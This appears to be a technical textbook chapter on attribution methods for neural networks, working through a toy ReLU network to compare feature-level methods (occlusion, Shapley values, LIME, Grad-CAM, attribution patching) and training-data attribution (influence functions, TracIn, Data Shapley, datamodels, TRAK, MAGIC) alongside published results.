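Larger units help only if their boundaries match the structure of the network, as the toy network shows. Its score is f = 2·h1 + h2, with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and h2 = ReLU(x3 − x4), and the image (1, 1, 1, 0) scores 3. Blacking out x1 and x2 together lowers the score by 2, and blacking out x3 and x4 together lowers it by 1. These drops add up to 3, so this grouping avoids the double counting that occlusion produced for single pixels. Grouping x1 with x3 and x2 with x4 brings the double counting back. Blacking out the first group lowers the score by 3 and blacking out the second lowers it by 2, because removing either x1 or x2 sets h1 to zero.

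Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, describe occlusion, LIME and Shapley values as variants of one procedure. Each method removes sets of units, records the outputs and summarises them in one number per unit. Another variant, RISE, takes the average output over all the combinations that include the unit. With a black baseline and equal weight on every combination, the summaries for the two groupings are:

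| Summary | {x1, x2} | {x3, x4} | Total | {x1, x3} | {x2, x4} | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Linear fit, as in LIME | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Average output when present, as in RISE | 2½ | 2 | 4½ | 2 | 1½ | 3½ |

The Shapley value and the linear fit give 2 and 1 under either grouping, so the mismatch can't be seen from the scores. For the group {x1, x3}, the 2 is an average, because adding the group to a black image raises the output by 1 and removing it from the full image lowers the output by 3. The mismatch does show up in the error of the linear fit, which is zero on all four outputs with the matching groups and ½ on each with the mismatched ones. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME can estimate this error from its own samples and present it to the user, which seems worth doing.

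Grouping also makes exact Shapley values feasible to compute, since ten regions have only 1,024 combinations. However, a group's value isn't always the sum of its members' values. Suppose the score is 3 only when three pixels are all present, and 0 otherwise. Treated separately, each pixel gets 1. If two of them are grouped, the score is split between two players instead of three, so the group and the remaining pixel get 1½ each.

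### Words and table columns

Words are the natural units of a text. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the words given the most credit included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. Because the units were meaningful to a person, it was easy to see at once that the classifier would fail outside this dataset.

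A table column, such as age or blood pressure, usually has a clear meaning, but the credit it receives still depends on the baseline. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) explains a prediction of mortality for a 74-year-old man. His age and sex received much of the credit when the baseline was the general population, but when it was other older men, sex received none, age received less and physical activity received more. Both answers are correct, and a doctor advising this patient would probably want the second.

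Tables can also have too many columns to read one by one. Chen and colleagues trained a network to detect Alzheimer's disease from the activity levels, or expression, of a very large number of genes. They assigned credit to known sets of genes that work together by adding up the credits of the genes in each set. They rescaled the totals because one gene can belong to several sets and would otherwise count more than once. They kept the credit of genes that belong to no set as a remainder.

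Removing columns can create impossible records, just as greying out superpixels creates unnatural images. Lin and colleagues show that two models that agree on all realistic data can still receive different attributions if the method tests them on unrealistic data. Other researchers have exploited this to hide models' reliance on sensitive columns from LIME and SHAP. Replacement values that fit the remaining columns avoid the problem because the models are then tested only on realistic records, but these values are harder to estimate, so simpler replacements are still common.

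### Segments as players

Better segmentation software has made it possible to use whole objects as units. *Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) divides an image into segments with the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines the objects in almost any picture. It then calculates a Shapley value for each segment, which measures the segment's average contribution to the class probability across combinations of the other segments. Even with random sampling of combinations, running the original classifier took more than 24 hours for one image. The method therefore trains a small substitute model for each image. This model takes the list of visible segments, approximates the classifier's internal features and passes them through the classifier's own final layer.

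Sun and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, by revealing the segments in order of credit and measuring how quickly the class probability rose. On ImageNet it scored 83.4, against 76.6 for LIME and 75.2 for DeepLIFT, both of which used superpixels. The reverse test deletes the segments, so a lower score is better. The method's lead there was small, at 23.8 against 25.3 for both LIME and DeepLIFT.

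Not all of this advantage comes from the segments. When the researchers kept the segments but replaced their substitute with a linear formula, the ImageNet score in a separate set of runs fell from 81.8 to 78.1, and the score on COCO, another collection of photographs, fell from 87.1 to 74.9. The method also inherits the errors of the segmentation model, which did less well on some unusual kinds of image in preliminary trials.

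Despite its name, the method assigns credit to regions. A concept has to recur across inputs, but the outline of a train in one photograph is a group of pixels, and nothing connects it with trains in other photographs.

### Searching very large images

A fixed set of regions works badly when the evidence is tiny. A scanned tissue slide can contain billions of pixels, with a tumour in only a small part of it. Large regions may mix the tumour with healthy tissue, while small regions would require an enormous number of model runs.

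Hierarchical methods start with large regions and divide only those that matter. h-Shap cuts a region into quadrants, calculates their exact Shapley values in 2⁴ = 16 model runs, and then repeats the process on the important quadrants. PartitionSHAP and ShapBPT repeatedly split the image in two. They estimate Owen values, a version of the Shapley value in which the members of a group are always added consecutively.

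In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) present a search that requires fewer runs of the network. It starts with 16 squares and replaces each in turn with coarse blocks of average colour. If replacing a square changes the score by more than a quarter of the largest change at that stage, the search divides that square into four and repeats the process. If at most k squares need dividing at each of ℓ stages, the search takes no more than 17 + 4kℓ runs. Doubling the side of the image quadruples the number of pixels but adds only one stage. In tests on artificial images with a single target, each doubling added an average of 4.7 runs.

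On slides of between 1 and 5.5 billion pixels, the method needed a median of 176 runs, including 127 to rank the regions the search leaves undivided. The researchers scored the credits against doctors' outlines of the tumours by the chance that a patch inside a tumour outranks one in the surrounding tissue. Their method reached 0.949 and h-Shap 0.922, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the one slide where they compared the number of runs, h-Shap took 27,968 and their method took 458.

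The search can miss duplicated evidence. If a slide contains two tumours and either is enough for a positive result, blurring one of them barely changes the score, so the search may divide neither square. Danese and colleagues state this limit and also report that Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internals, located the tumours better than their method did.

### The Sum-of-Parts bound

You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, prove that for some functions, credits to single features must be wrong about certain combinations, however the credits are chosen. Their subject is networks that calculate a prediction as a sum of contributions αᵢ, each from a group of features Gᵢ, so that the attribution is part of the model. To test such contributions against a target function f*, they keep the features in a set S, set all the others to zero, and define the insertion error

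error(S) = | f*(x_S) − f*(0) − Σ αᵢ |

where the sum includes only groups that lie entirely within S. The total error adds this up over every possible S.

The theorem assumes binary features split into three parts of equal size, S₁, S₂ and S₃. The target is the product of all the features in S₁ and S₂, plus the product of all those in S₂ and S₃. If each feature forms its own group, the total insertion error has a lower bound that holds for any choice of credits.

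The smallest case is f* = x1·x2 + x2·x3, with all three features equal to 1. Before taking absolute values, the error is 2 − α₁ − α₂ − α₃ for {x1, x2, x3}, −α₁ − α₃ for {x1, x3}, and −α₂ for {x2}. Subtracting the last two from the first cancels the credits and leaves 2, so the absolute values of these three errors sum to at least 2. The total error over all feature subsets is therefore also at least 2. Credits of 0, 1 and 0 reach that minimum, while the Shapley values of ½, 1 and ½ give a total of 4.

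Groups remove the error completely. A credit of 1 for {x1, x2} and 1 for {x2, x3} gives the right answer for every combination. You et al. prove that, in general, a polynomial with m terms needs at most m groups. But these two groups share x2, whereas superpixels never overlap, and no division of the three features into separate regions would bring the error to zero.

You and colleagues also calculated the bound for increasing numbers of features and found that it rises roughly exponentially. This growth rate comes from a curve fitted to numerical results, not from the theorem. Because the number of combinations doubles with every added feature, the total error over all of them can grow while the average shrinks. In this family of functions, giving all d features a credit of zero produces a total error of only 2·2^(d/3), spread over 2^d combinations. The bound proves that single-feature credits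 can't describe such a function exactly, but not that they get worse on a typical combination as the number of features grows.

The paper's own model learns which image patches to group. One trained component selects up to 20 overlapping groups, each containing the 20% of patches that score highest for that group. An existing classifier then makes a prediction from each group alone, and a second trained component weights each prediction. The model outperforms earlier networks of this type on image and language tasks. The groups' contributions add up to the model's prediction by design, but the components that select and weight the groups are themselves networks, and the attribution does not explain how they arrive at those groups and weights.

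### The activation cube

Internal units come from the network's own layers, so they need no segmentation. Each cell in the activation cube described earlier is a neuron, which runs one channel's detector at one position. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses units like these to examine whether something like "floppy ear", detected at that position, mattered, rather than whether a pixel's colour did.

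Suppose a layer has two positions and two channels, one for ears and one for grass. The activations are 2 and 2 for ears, and 0 and 3 for grass. The gradients of the class score are 4 and 0 for ears, and −1 and −1 for grass. Multiplying activation by gradient gives the credit of each neuron:

| | Left | Right | Channel total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Grass | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Position total | 8 | −3 | 5 |

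The position totals show where the evidence is, and the channel totals show what it consists of. Only the four neuron credits show both. But a layer in a real network has hundreds of channels and tens of thousands of neurons, too many for a person to inspect. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* therefore also combines neurons that are active together into a few groups, although it has to compute new groups for every image.

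### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM is the most familiar method that uses this cube. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, apply it to the last convolutional layer, where they expect the best compromise between meaningful detectors and precise positions. The method first calculates the gradient of the class score y with respect to every activation in the layer. It then averages the gradients over the Z positions of each channel k to obtain one weight per channel:

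αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Finally, it multiplies each channel's activations Aᵏ by the channel's weight, adds up the channels at each position and sets negative results to zero:

L = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ )

In the example above, the weight is (4 + 0)/2 = 2 for ears and −1 for grass. The left position gets 2·2 − 1·0 = 4 and the right position gets 2·2 − 1·3 = 1. The ReLU changes nothing because both scores are positive.

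Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, it highlights a different animal for each label, whereas guided backpropagation produces almost the same map for both. Selvaraju and colleagues also used Grad-CAM maps to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet photographs. On the network VGG-16, the box for the top prediction was wrong in 56.5% of cases, compared with 61.1% for a method based on plain gradients. These error rates measure how well a map locates the object, not how faithful it is to the network.

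Grad-CAM assigns credit to regions, because a method's level depends on which units its final numbers belong to, and Grad-CAM's output has one number for each position in the layer. It is hard to place among the levels because it calculates channel weights as an intermediate step and software displays the result over the pixels. In VGG-16 the regions form a 14 × 14 grid. Enlarging the grid to the size of the photograph makes it look smooth but adds no information about single pixels. If a user instead sums αₖAᵏ, the weight of channel k times its activation map, over all positions, the result is an attribution to channels. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged map by guided backpropagation to produce pixel scores, but the doubts about guided backpropagation also apply to it.

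Even when read only as credit to regions, the map can mislead. In the example, Grad-CAM gives the right position +1, although the neuron credits there add up to −3. The score does not depend on the ear on the right, where the gradient is 0, but Grad-CAM applies the averaged weight of 2 to both positions, so it gives the ear on the right credit that belongs to the ear on the left.

This can't happen in networks that average each channel over all positions and then apply a single linear layer, because each channel's gradient is the same at every position. For these networks, Grad-CAM reduces to an older method called class activation mapping (CAM). Without the final ReLU, the CAM map divides the class score exactly among positions, apart from any constant term. In other networks, Grad-CAM is reliable only to the extent that a channel's gradients are similar across positions.

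### Influence-directed explanations

Grad-CAM explains one image at a time. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, wanted internal units that matter for a whole class. They cut the network at a chosen layer, so that f(x) = g(h(x)), where h calculates the layer's activations z and g turns them into the output. The influence of unit j is its average gradient over a distribution P of inputs:

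χⱼ = ∫ (∂g/∂zⱼ at h(x)) · P(x) dx

If P contains one image, this is the ordinary gradient. If P contains all images of pelicans, it describes what generally drives the score for "pelican". The output can also be a difference between two scores. When the researchers examined why VGG-16 labels a car "sports car" rather than "convertible", the most influential unit responded to the region of the hard roof.

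Influence is a rate of change, not a share of the output. In the toy network, h1 has an influence of 2 even for a black image, where it is inactive and contributes nothing.

To test the measure, Leino and colleagues built "experts" for five ImageNet classes. They ranked the 4,096 neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer by influence on a class, kept those with the strongest positive and negative influence, and set the rest to zero. The table gives recall, the share of a class's images that the network recognises. For comparison, the researchers also chose neurons by average activation.

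| Class | Whole network | Expert by influence | Expert by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

None of the experts mistook an image of another class for its own. The best ones used less than a quarter of the neurons, and as few as 1% were enough to match the whole network. Experts based on activation needed at least half the neurons to match it. A neuron can evidently be very active without affecting the prediction, so finding the most active channels is a poor substitute for attribution. The recall figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried many expert sizes and selected those with the best recall.

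The researchers also tested whether the rankings carry over from one image to another. They switched off internal units or pixels in order of influence, using either a separate ranking for each image or one average ranking for the class. For internal units, the two rankings reduced the score almost equally fast. For pixels ranked by integrated gradients, the average ranking did clearly worse. This is expected, since a pelican can appear anywhere in a photograph, while the neurons that respond to it stay the same.

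### Component attribution

In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) assign credit to components, which are groups of a network's parameters such as convolutional filters or attention heads. Their method, COAR, follows the same plan as LIME. It switches off random sets of components, records the output each time and fits a linear formula with one coefficient per component. The output is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class.

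For a ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters, Shah and colleagues ran each image 100,000 times with a random 5% of the filters set to zero. They fitted a linear formula to the results and used its coefficients to predict the effect of new random sets. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true outputs, compared with 0.34 for predictions based on switching off one filter at a time. Effects measured one by one are therefore a poor guide to what happens when many filters are switched off together. A correlation of 0.65 still means that the linear formula accounts for only about two fifths of the variation, and much of the rest presumably comes from interactions between filters.

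The credits were still accurate enough to guide changes to the network's behaviour. Switching off eight filters cut its accuracy on images of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left its overall accuracy intact. In another experiment, the researchers trained a network on images in which a small blue square often accompanied the label "airplane". Adding the square to test images reduced accuracy to 37%, and switching off 25 components restored it to 84%.

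These edits are better evidence for the attributions than a plausible picture, because they test a prediction about the network itself. But Shah and colleagues caution that setting weights to zero doesn't truly remove a component, because the later layers still receive an input from it, which may be unlike any they received in training. Zero is one possible baseline, and the choice of baseline affects the credits for internal units too.

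### Attribution patching in language models

Researchers who study language models often take their baseline from a second prompt. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, such as a name. Activation patching then repeats the first run but replaces one component's activation with its value from the second. The change in the output, for example in the probability of the correct next word, is the component's effect.

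Each component requires its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that for a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

where a and a′ are the component's activations on the first and second prompts, and M is the output measure. This is the gradient multiplied by the difference from a baseline, as at the pixel level, but applied to activations.

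The estimate is exact only if everything after the component is linear. With the toy image as the first input and a black image as the second, patching h1 changes it from 1 to 0, and the estimate of −2 is correct. But the sum inside h1, before the ReLU, changes from 1 to −1, so its estimate is −2 · 2 = −4, while the true effect is still −2. If the images are swapped, the sum starts at −1, where the ReLU is flat. The gradient and the estimate are then both 0, although patching would raise the score by 2.

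Kramár and colleagues found many misses of this second kind in language models, mainly where an attention weight is already close to its maximum and hardly responds to small changes. They address this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the later steps. Misses also occur when a component's direct effect nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. If these effects are +10 and −9, the total is 1, but overestimating the size of the indirect effect by a tenth reduces the estimate to 0.1. Blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the results makes such misses less likely. The researchers use the estimates to draw up a shortlist to check with exact patching.

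Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the curvature of the network after the patched component. If δ = a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives of M, the error is

½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder

Dividing the size of the first term by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score. A score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. When the patch is small, adding the term to the estimate corrects most of the error but requires one more backward pass. For larger patches, splitting the change into several steps reduced the error by up to 82% on the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

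This correction relies on smooth functions, which many language models use. It would not help the toy network, because a ReLU has no curvature on either side of its corner. The wrong estimate of −4 would get a reliability score of 0, which indicates no problem.

Some pixel-level methods also apply at the feature level. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes one that averages the gradient along the straight line between the two runs, as integrated gradients does, and another that replaces the gradient with layer-wise relevance propagation. Researchers use both to find circuits, small sets of components that together produce a behaviour, and in related work they draw the connections as attribution graphs.

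The errors of attribution patching may be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components caused 80% of the error in GPT-2, a small language model, and that errors on one set of prompts closely matched those on another. Measuring a few components exactly could therefore correct much of the total error. Good results on one model may not carry over to another, however. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and exact effects in π0.5, a model that controls robots from camera images and written instructions, and found no statistically significant correlation (0.089). Altering the directions in the instructions had the largest positive estimated effect of any change tested, but its exact effect was negative.

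### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

All these methods can assign the right amount of credit to a neuron without making clear what the neuron represents. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A well-known example in the image network GoogLeNet responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses GoogLeNet because its neurons seem unusually meaningful, so the problem may well be worse in other networks.

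This neuron's two roles are easier to separate in a single photograph. If the picture shows a cat and no car, a credit of +2 for the neuron presumably concerns the cat. Averages over many images are harder to interpret because they mix the two roles. Editing is also riskier, since switching the neuron off to change how the network treats cars may affect cats. The chain-link fence experiment shows that such side effects can be small, as no other class lost much accuracy, but its method selected, from thousands of filters, those that mattered little for other images.

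The objection therefore applies to the choice of unit, not to how the credits are calculated. A meaningful property may correspond to a combination of many neurons rather than to a single neuron or channel, which is why concept-level methods look for directions in a layer's activation space or learn a dictionary of them.

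## Instance level: credit to training examples

Instance-level attribution credits a prediction to the model's training examples, such as the images from which a neuron learned to respond to both cats and cars.

The word "instance" has three meanings in this field. It often means the single input whose prediction someone wants to explain, so "instance-level explanation" is another term for a local explanation. In the toy network, this input is the image (1, 1, 1, 0). An attribution divides the image's score of 3 among other units, so the image as a whole gets no share. In computer vision, an instance is often one object in a picture, such as one sheep in a flock. An object is a group of pixels, so credit to it belongs to the feature level.

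Only the remaining meaning of "instance", a training example, adds a new kind of unit. A training example is not part of the input or the network, so painting over pixels or switching off channels cannot remove it. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) contrasts heatmaps over the tokens of a text with this kind of credit, which traces a prediction back to the model's training data. Researchers call this instance attribution, data attribution or training data attribution.

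### Leaving one example out

To trace the toy network's score to training data, the weights have to come from data. Suppose the hidden layer is fixed and only the last layer, f = w1·h1 + w2·h2, learns from two training images:

- A is the image (1, 1, 0, 0), with hidden values (1, 0) and a target of 2.
- B is the image (0, 0, 1, 0), with hidden values (0, 1) and a target of 1.

The fitting rule is minimum-norm least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest sum of squares among all those that minimize the squared error. Under this rule, A sets w1 to 2 and B sets w2 to 1, which gives the same network as before and a score of 3 for the image (1, 1, 1, 0).

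Leave-one-out attribution retrains the model without one example and credits that example with the drop in the output. Without A, nothing determines w1, so the rule sets it to 0 and the score falls from 3 to 1, which gives A a credit of 2. Without B, the score falls to 2, so B gets 1. These credits are complete because they add up to 3, the difference between the original score and the baseline score of 0 for a model without any training data.

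This takes one retraining per training example. With two images that is trivial, but a modern dataset has millions.

### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics that estimates the effect of leaving an example out without retraining. Let L(z, θ) be the loss, a measure of the error that a model with parameters θ makes on example z. The derivation has four steps:

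1. Training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise R(θ), the average loss over all n examples. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇R(θ̂) = 0.
2. Giving z a little extra weight ε moves the minimum to a new point θ_ε, where ∇R(θ_ε) + ε∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n.
3. For a tiny ε, the gradient of R at the new point is approximately H(θ_ε − θ̂), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R. Solving for the shift gives θ_ε − θ̂ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
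4. Setting ε to −1/n and multiplying by the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters gives the change in the output when z is gone. The credit for z is this change with its sign reversed:

a_z = −(1/n) · ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Koh and Liang mostly use the loss on a test example in place of the output f. In either form, ∇L gives the direction in which z moves the parameters, H⁻¹ measures how weakly the other examples constrain that movement, and ∇f measures how much the prediction changes as the parameters move.

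The formula relies on several approximations:

- It assumes that training reached an exact minimum. Developers usually stop neural networks earlier.
- It assumes that the loss is smooth and curves upwards in every direction, because otherwise H may have no usable inverse. The loss of a deep network is flat in some directions and curves downwards in others. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of H. This amounts to a penalty on large changes in the parameters, so the result belongs to a slightly different training problem.
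- It extends the effect of a tiny change in weight, in a straight line, to complete removal.
- It treats the output as a linear function of the parameters.
- In practice it also uses an estimate of H⁻¹, since a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries.

Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched the effects of actual retraining for a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not reached a minimum, the estimates for the 100 most influential examples, calculated with damping, had a correlation of 0.86 with the true effects. When the loss had a sharp corner, like that of a ReLU, the formula greatly overestimated the effects, because second derivatives do not reflect how near the corner is. Replacing the corner with a smooth curve for the calculation raised the correlation to 0.95.

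The formula fails on the toy network, giving A and B zero credit instead of 2 and 1. The fitted weights reproduce both targets exactly, so both loss gradients are zero. Any positive weight on A keeps w1 at 2. The score drops only when the weight reaches exactly zero, so a derivative can't measure the drop.

A penalty on large weights improves the estimate, but it is still poor. If the fit minimises half the squared errors plus ½(w1² + w2²), the weights become 1 and ½. Removing A then lowers the score by 1, but the formula gives a drop of only ½. With ten copies of A in the data, the estimated effect of removing one is 91% of the true effect. The approximation therefore works best when no single example has much effect on the fit.

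Influence credits also lack completeness. At an exact minimum of the average loss, the gradients of all the examples cancel, so the credits sum to zero whatever the output is. This is expected, because doubling the weight of every example doesn't move the minimum. The credits therefore show how examples compare with one another, but don't divide up the score of 3.

### Following the training run

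Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduce TracIn, which needs neither the Hessian nor an exact minimum. TracIn follows the loss on a test example during training. Its ideal form assumes that training uses one example at a time, and credits each example with the total drop in test loss over the steps that used it. These credits add up exactly to the test loss before training minus the test loss after it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls TracIn the integrated gradients of training data, because it splits a difference between two end points along a path, in this case from the initial parameters to the final ones.

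Suppose the toy network starts with both weights at 0, the correct score for the image (1, 1, 1, 0) is 3, and the loss is ½(f − 3)². The initial loss is 4½. With a step size of 1, one step on A sets w1 to 2 and lowers the loss to ½, and a step on B then lowers it to 0. A's credit is therefore 4 and B's is ½. If B comes first, its credit is 2½ and A's is 2. The total is 4½ either way, but the split depends on the order. Tracing the score instead of the loss removes this effect here, because A adds 2 to the score and B adds 1 in either order.

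The ideal form would require the test example to be present during training, and *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, describes its one-example steps as unrealistic. Pruthi and colleagues therefore approximate the drop in loss at each step by

η · ∇L(test) · ∇L(z)

where η is the step size and the dot between the gradients is their dot product. An example gets credit if its gradient points in the same direction as that of the test example. Each member of a batch receives its own share in this way. The approximation needs small steps. In the toy run that starts with A, it gives 6 and 1 instead of 4 and ½. In a digit classifier with realistic steps, its values had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss. To avoid replaying the whole run, the practical version adds up these products at a few saved checkpoints.

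To compare TracIn with influence functions, the researchers gave wrong labels to 10% of the 50,000 small training photographs in CIFAR-10. They then ranked every training image by its influence on its own loss, an influence that tends to be high for mislabelled images. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, while the first fifth of the influence-function ranking contained less than half. This is useful for cleaning data, but finding unusual examples is a different task from explaining a particular prediction.

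### Copies, and the Shapley value of data

Leave-one-out fails when the toy network's training set contains a copy of A. Removing either one changes nothing, because the other keeps w1 at 2, so both get zero credit even though together they account for two thirds of the score. Occlusion fails in the same way when two pixels carry the same information. Pruthi and colleagues raise this objection to leave-one-out in general, since real datasets often contain near copies.

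The table shows the credits in the toy example before and after the copy is added. TracIn computes the score here, with a step size of 0.1 and many passes through the data.

| Method | A | B | Total | A | Copy of A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Influence function | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TracIn, ideal form | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1 | 3 |
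| Shapley value | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The Shapley value assigns 1 each to A, its copy, and B. A joins before its copy in half of the orders. Whichever of the two joins first adds 2 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 1.

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed using the Shapley value to credit training data, a method they called Data Shapley. The players are training examples, and the value of a set is the performance of a model trained on only that set. They justify the method by the usual conditions for the Shapley value, except that they do not require the credits to sum to the total, so the values are fixed only up to a constant factor. An example's credit for a sum of performance measures is the sum of its credits for each measure, so its value for a whole test set is the sum of its values for the individual predictions. This connects local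 and global explanations.

Whether copies should share credit equally is open to dispute. Zhang and colleagues list it as a limitation of leave-one-out and influence functions that duplicates get identical scores, and say that TracIn avoids this. But Ghorbani and Zou's condition requires identical scores for interchangeable examples, and the difference between 1.05 and 0.95 in the table reflects only the order of the steps. The checkpoint version of TracIn removes that difference, since identical examples have identical gradients at every checkpoint. Treating copies equally creates a different problem if people are paid for their data. Someone who uploads two copies of another person's A gets 4/3 points out of 2, leaving the original contributor with 2/3. Ghorbani and Zou do not propose paying people exactly by these values.

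Calculating the values exactly would require training the model 2ⁿ times for n examples. Data Shapley instead estimates them by adding examples in random orders, retraining after each addition, and stopping once performance is close to that of the full dataset. A faster version trains for one pass and treats each update as the example's contribution. In three tests with mislabelled data, Data Shapley found the wrong labels soonest, while leave-one-out did little better than random inspection in two of them.

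In another experiment, the researchers adapted a gender classifier to a more balanced population by deleting photographs with negative value and giving more weight to valuable ones. Its accuracy rose from 84.1% to 91.5%. All the photographs with negative value showed men, who were overrepresented in the training data. As in the toy network, the researchers trained only the last layer, which takes much less computation than retraining a full network.

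The value of an example also depends on the other examples, the learning algorithm and the performance measure. *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) calls dependence on one fixed dataset a fundamental limitation and studies a version of the Shapley value that averages over datasets drawn from the same source. For large language models, *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) describes a faster method, In-Run Data Shapley, which approximates Shapley values during a single training run.

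### Datamodels and the linear datamodeling score

Another way to handle combinations of examples is to measure many of them and fit a formula. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on random subsets of the training data and recorded each classifier's output for a chosen image, using the same difference between class scores as in COAR. They then fitted a linear formula as LIME does, with training examples in place of superpixels, and used Lasso to set most coefficients to zero. For the toy data with the copy of A, a plain linear fit over all eight subsets gives 1 to each example, as the Shapley value does, but adds a constant of ½, so it predicts 3½ for the full dataset instead of 3.

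Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. A machine with eight processors can train 40,000 networks a day, so this takes over a week, but the same networks can be used to explain every image. The resulting predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average outputs of networks trained on new random halves.

The coefficients also predicted the effects of targeted removals. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images (0.4% of the data) was enough to cause a misclassification. Mislabeling 35 training images had the same effect. These results are much stronger evidence than a gallery of plausible training images, because they show that the coefficients predict what happens when the data change.

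Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned this idea into a test for any method. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, takes random subsets S₁, …, S_m of the training data, all of the same size, and retrains the model on each. For every subset, the method's prediction is the sum of the credits of the examples it contains. The score is the rank correlation between predictions and true outputs:

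LDS = ρ( [f(x; S₁), …, f(x; S_m)], [Σ aᵢ over S₁, …, Σ aᵢ over S_m] )

Credits that put the subsets in the correct order score 1. Estimating the LDS takes 100 to 500 retrained models.

The LDS can depend heavily on the size of the subsets. In the toy data with a copy of A, the leave-one-out credits are 0 for A, 0 for its copy and 1 for B. For subsets of two examples, these credits predict 0 for A with its copy and 1 for B with either of them. The true scores are 2 and 3, so the order is correct and the LDS is 1. For subsets of one example, the credits rank B first, but B alone scores 1 and A alone scores 2, so the LDS is −1. The Shapley credits predict the same total for every subset of a given size, so they can't rank the subsets at all. The LDS therefore measures how well credits predict the effect of removing a particular share of the data, not whether they divide the output fairly. Because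 it compares only ranks, it doesn't show whether the predicted changes have the right size.

### TRAK and exact influence

Park and colleagues wanted the accuracy of datamodels without thousands of trainings. Their method, TRAK, approximates the network by a model that is linear in the network's gradients. It calculates the gradient of the output for each example, compresses it by multiplying it by a random matrix, and applies a known leave-one-out formula for linear classifiers. In simplified form, with one trained network, the credit of example i is

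aᵢ = gᵀ (GᵀG)⁻¹ gᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)

where g and gᵢ are the compressed gradients for the explained input and for example i, the rows of G are the compressed gradients of all the training examples, and pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to example i's correct label. An example gets a large credit if its gradient resembles that of the explained input in a way that few others do, and if the network has not yet fitted it well. TRAK averages over a handful of networks. On an image task and a language task, it could match datamodels in LDS while running 100 to 1,000 times faster. Estimators based on influence functions did much worse on the same tasks.

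*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) offers strong evidence that these failures come from the approximations, not from the idea of influence functions. The failures had led to the objection that influence functions are too fragile for deep networks. MAGIC gives each training example an adjustable weight and calculates the exact derivative of the final output with respect to all these weights. It does this by going backwards through the whole training run, one update at a time, much as an ordinary gradient calculation goes backwards through the layers. It needs no Hessian and no exact minimum.

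When the researchers removed random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, to follow instructions, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predicted losses were also close to the actual losses in absolute size, which the LDS does not measure.

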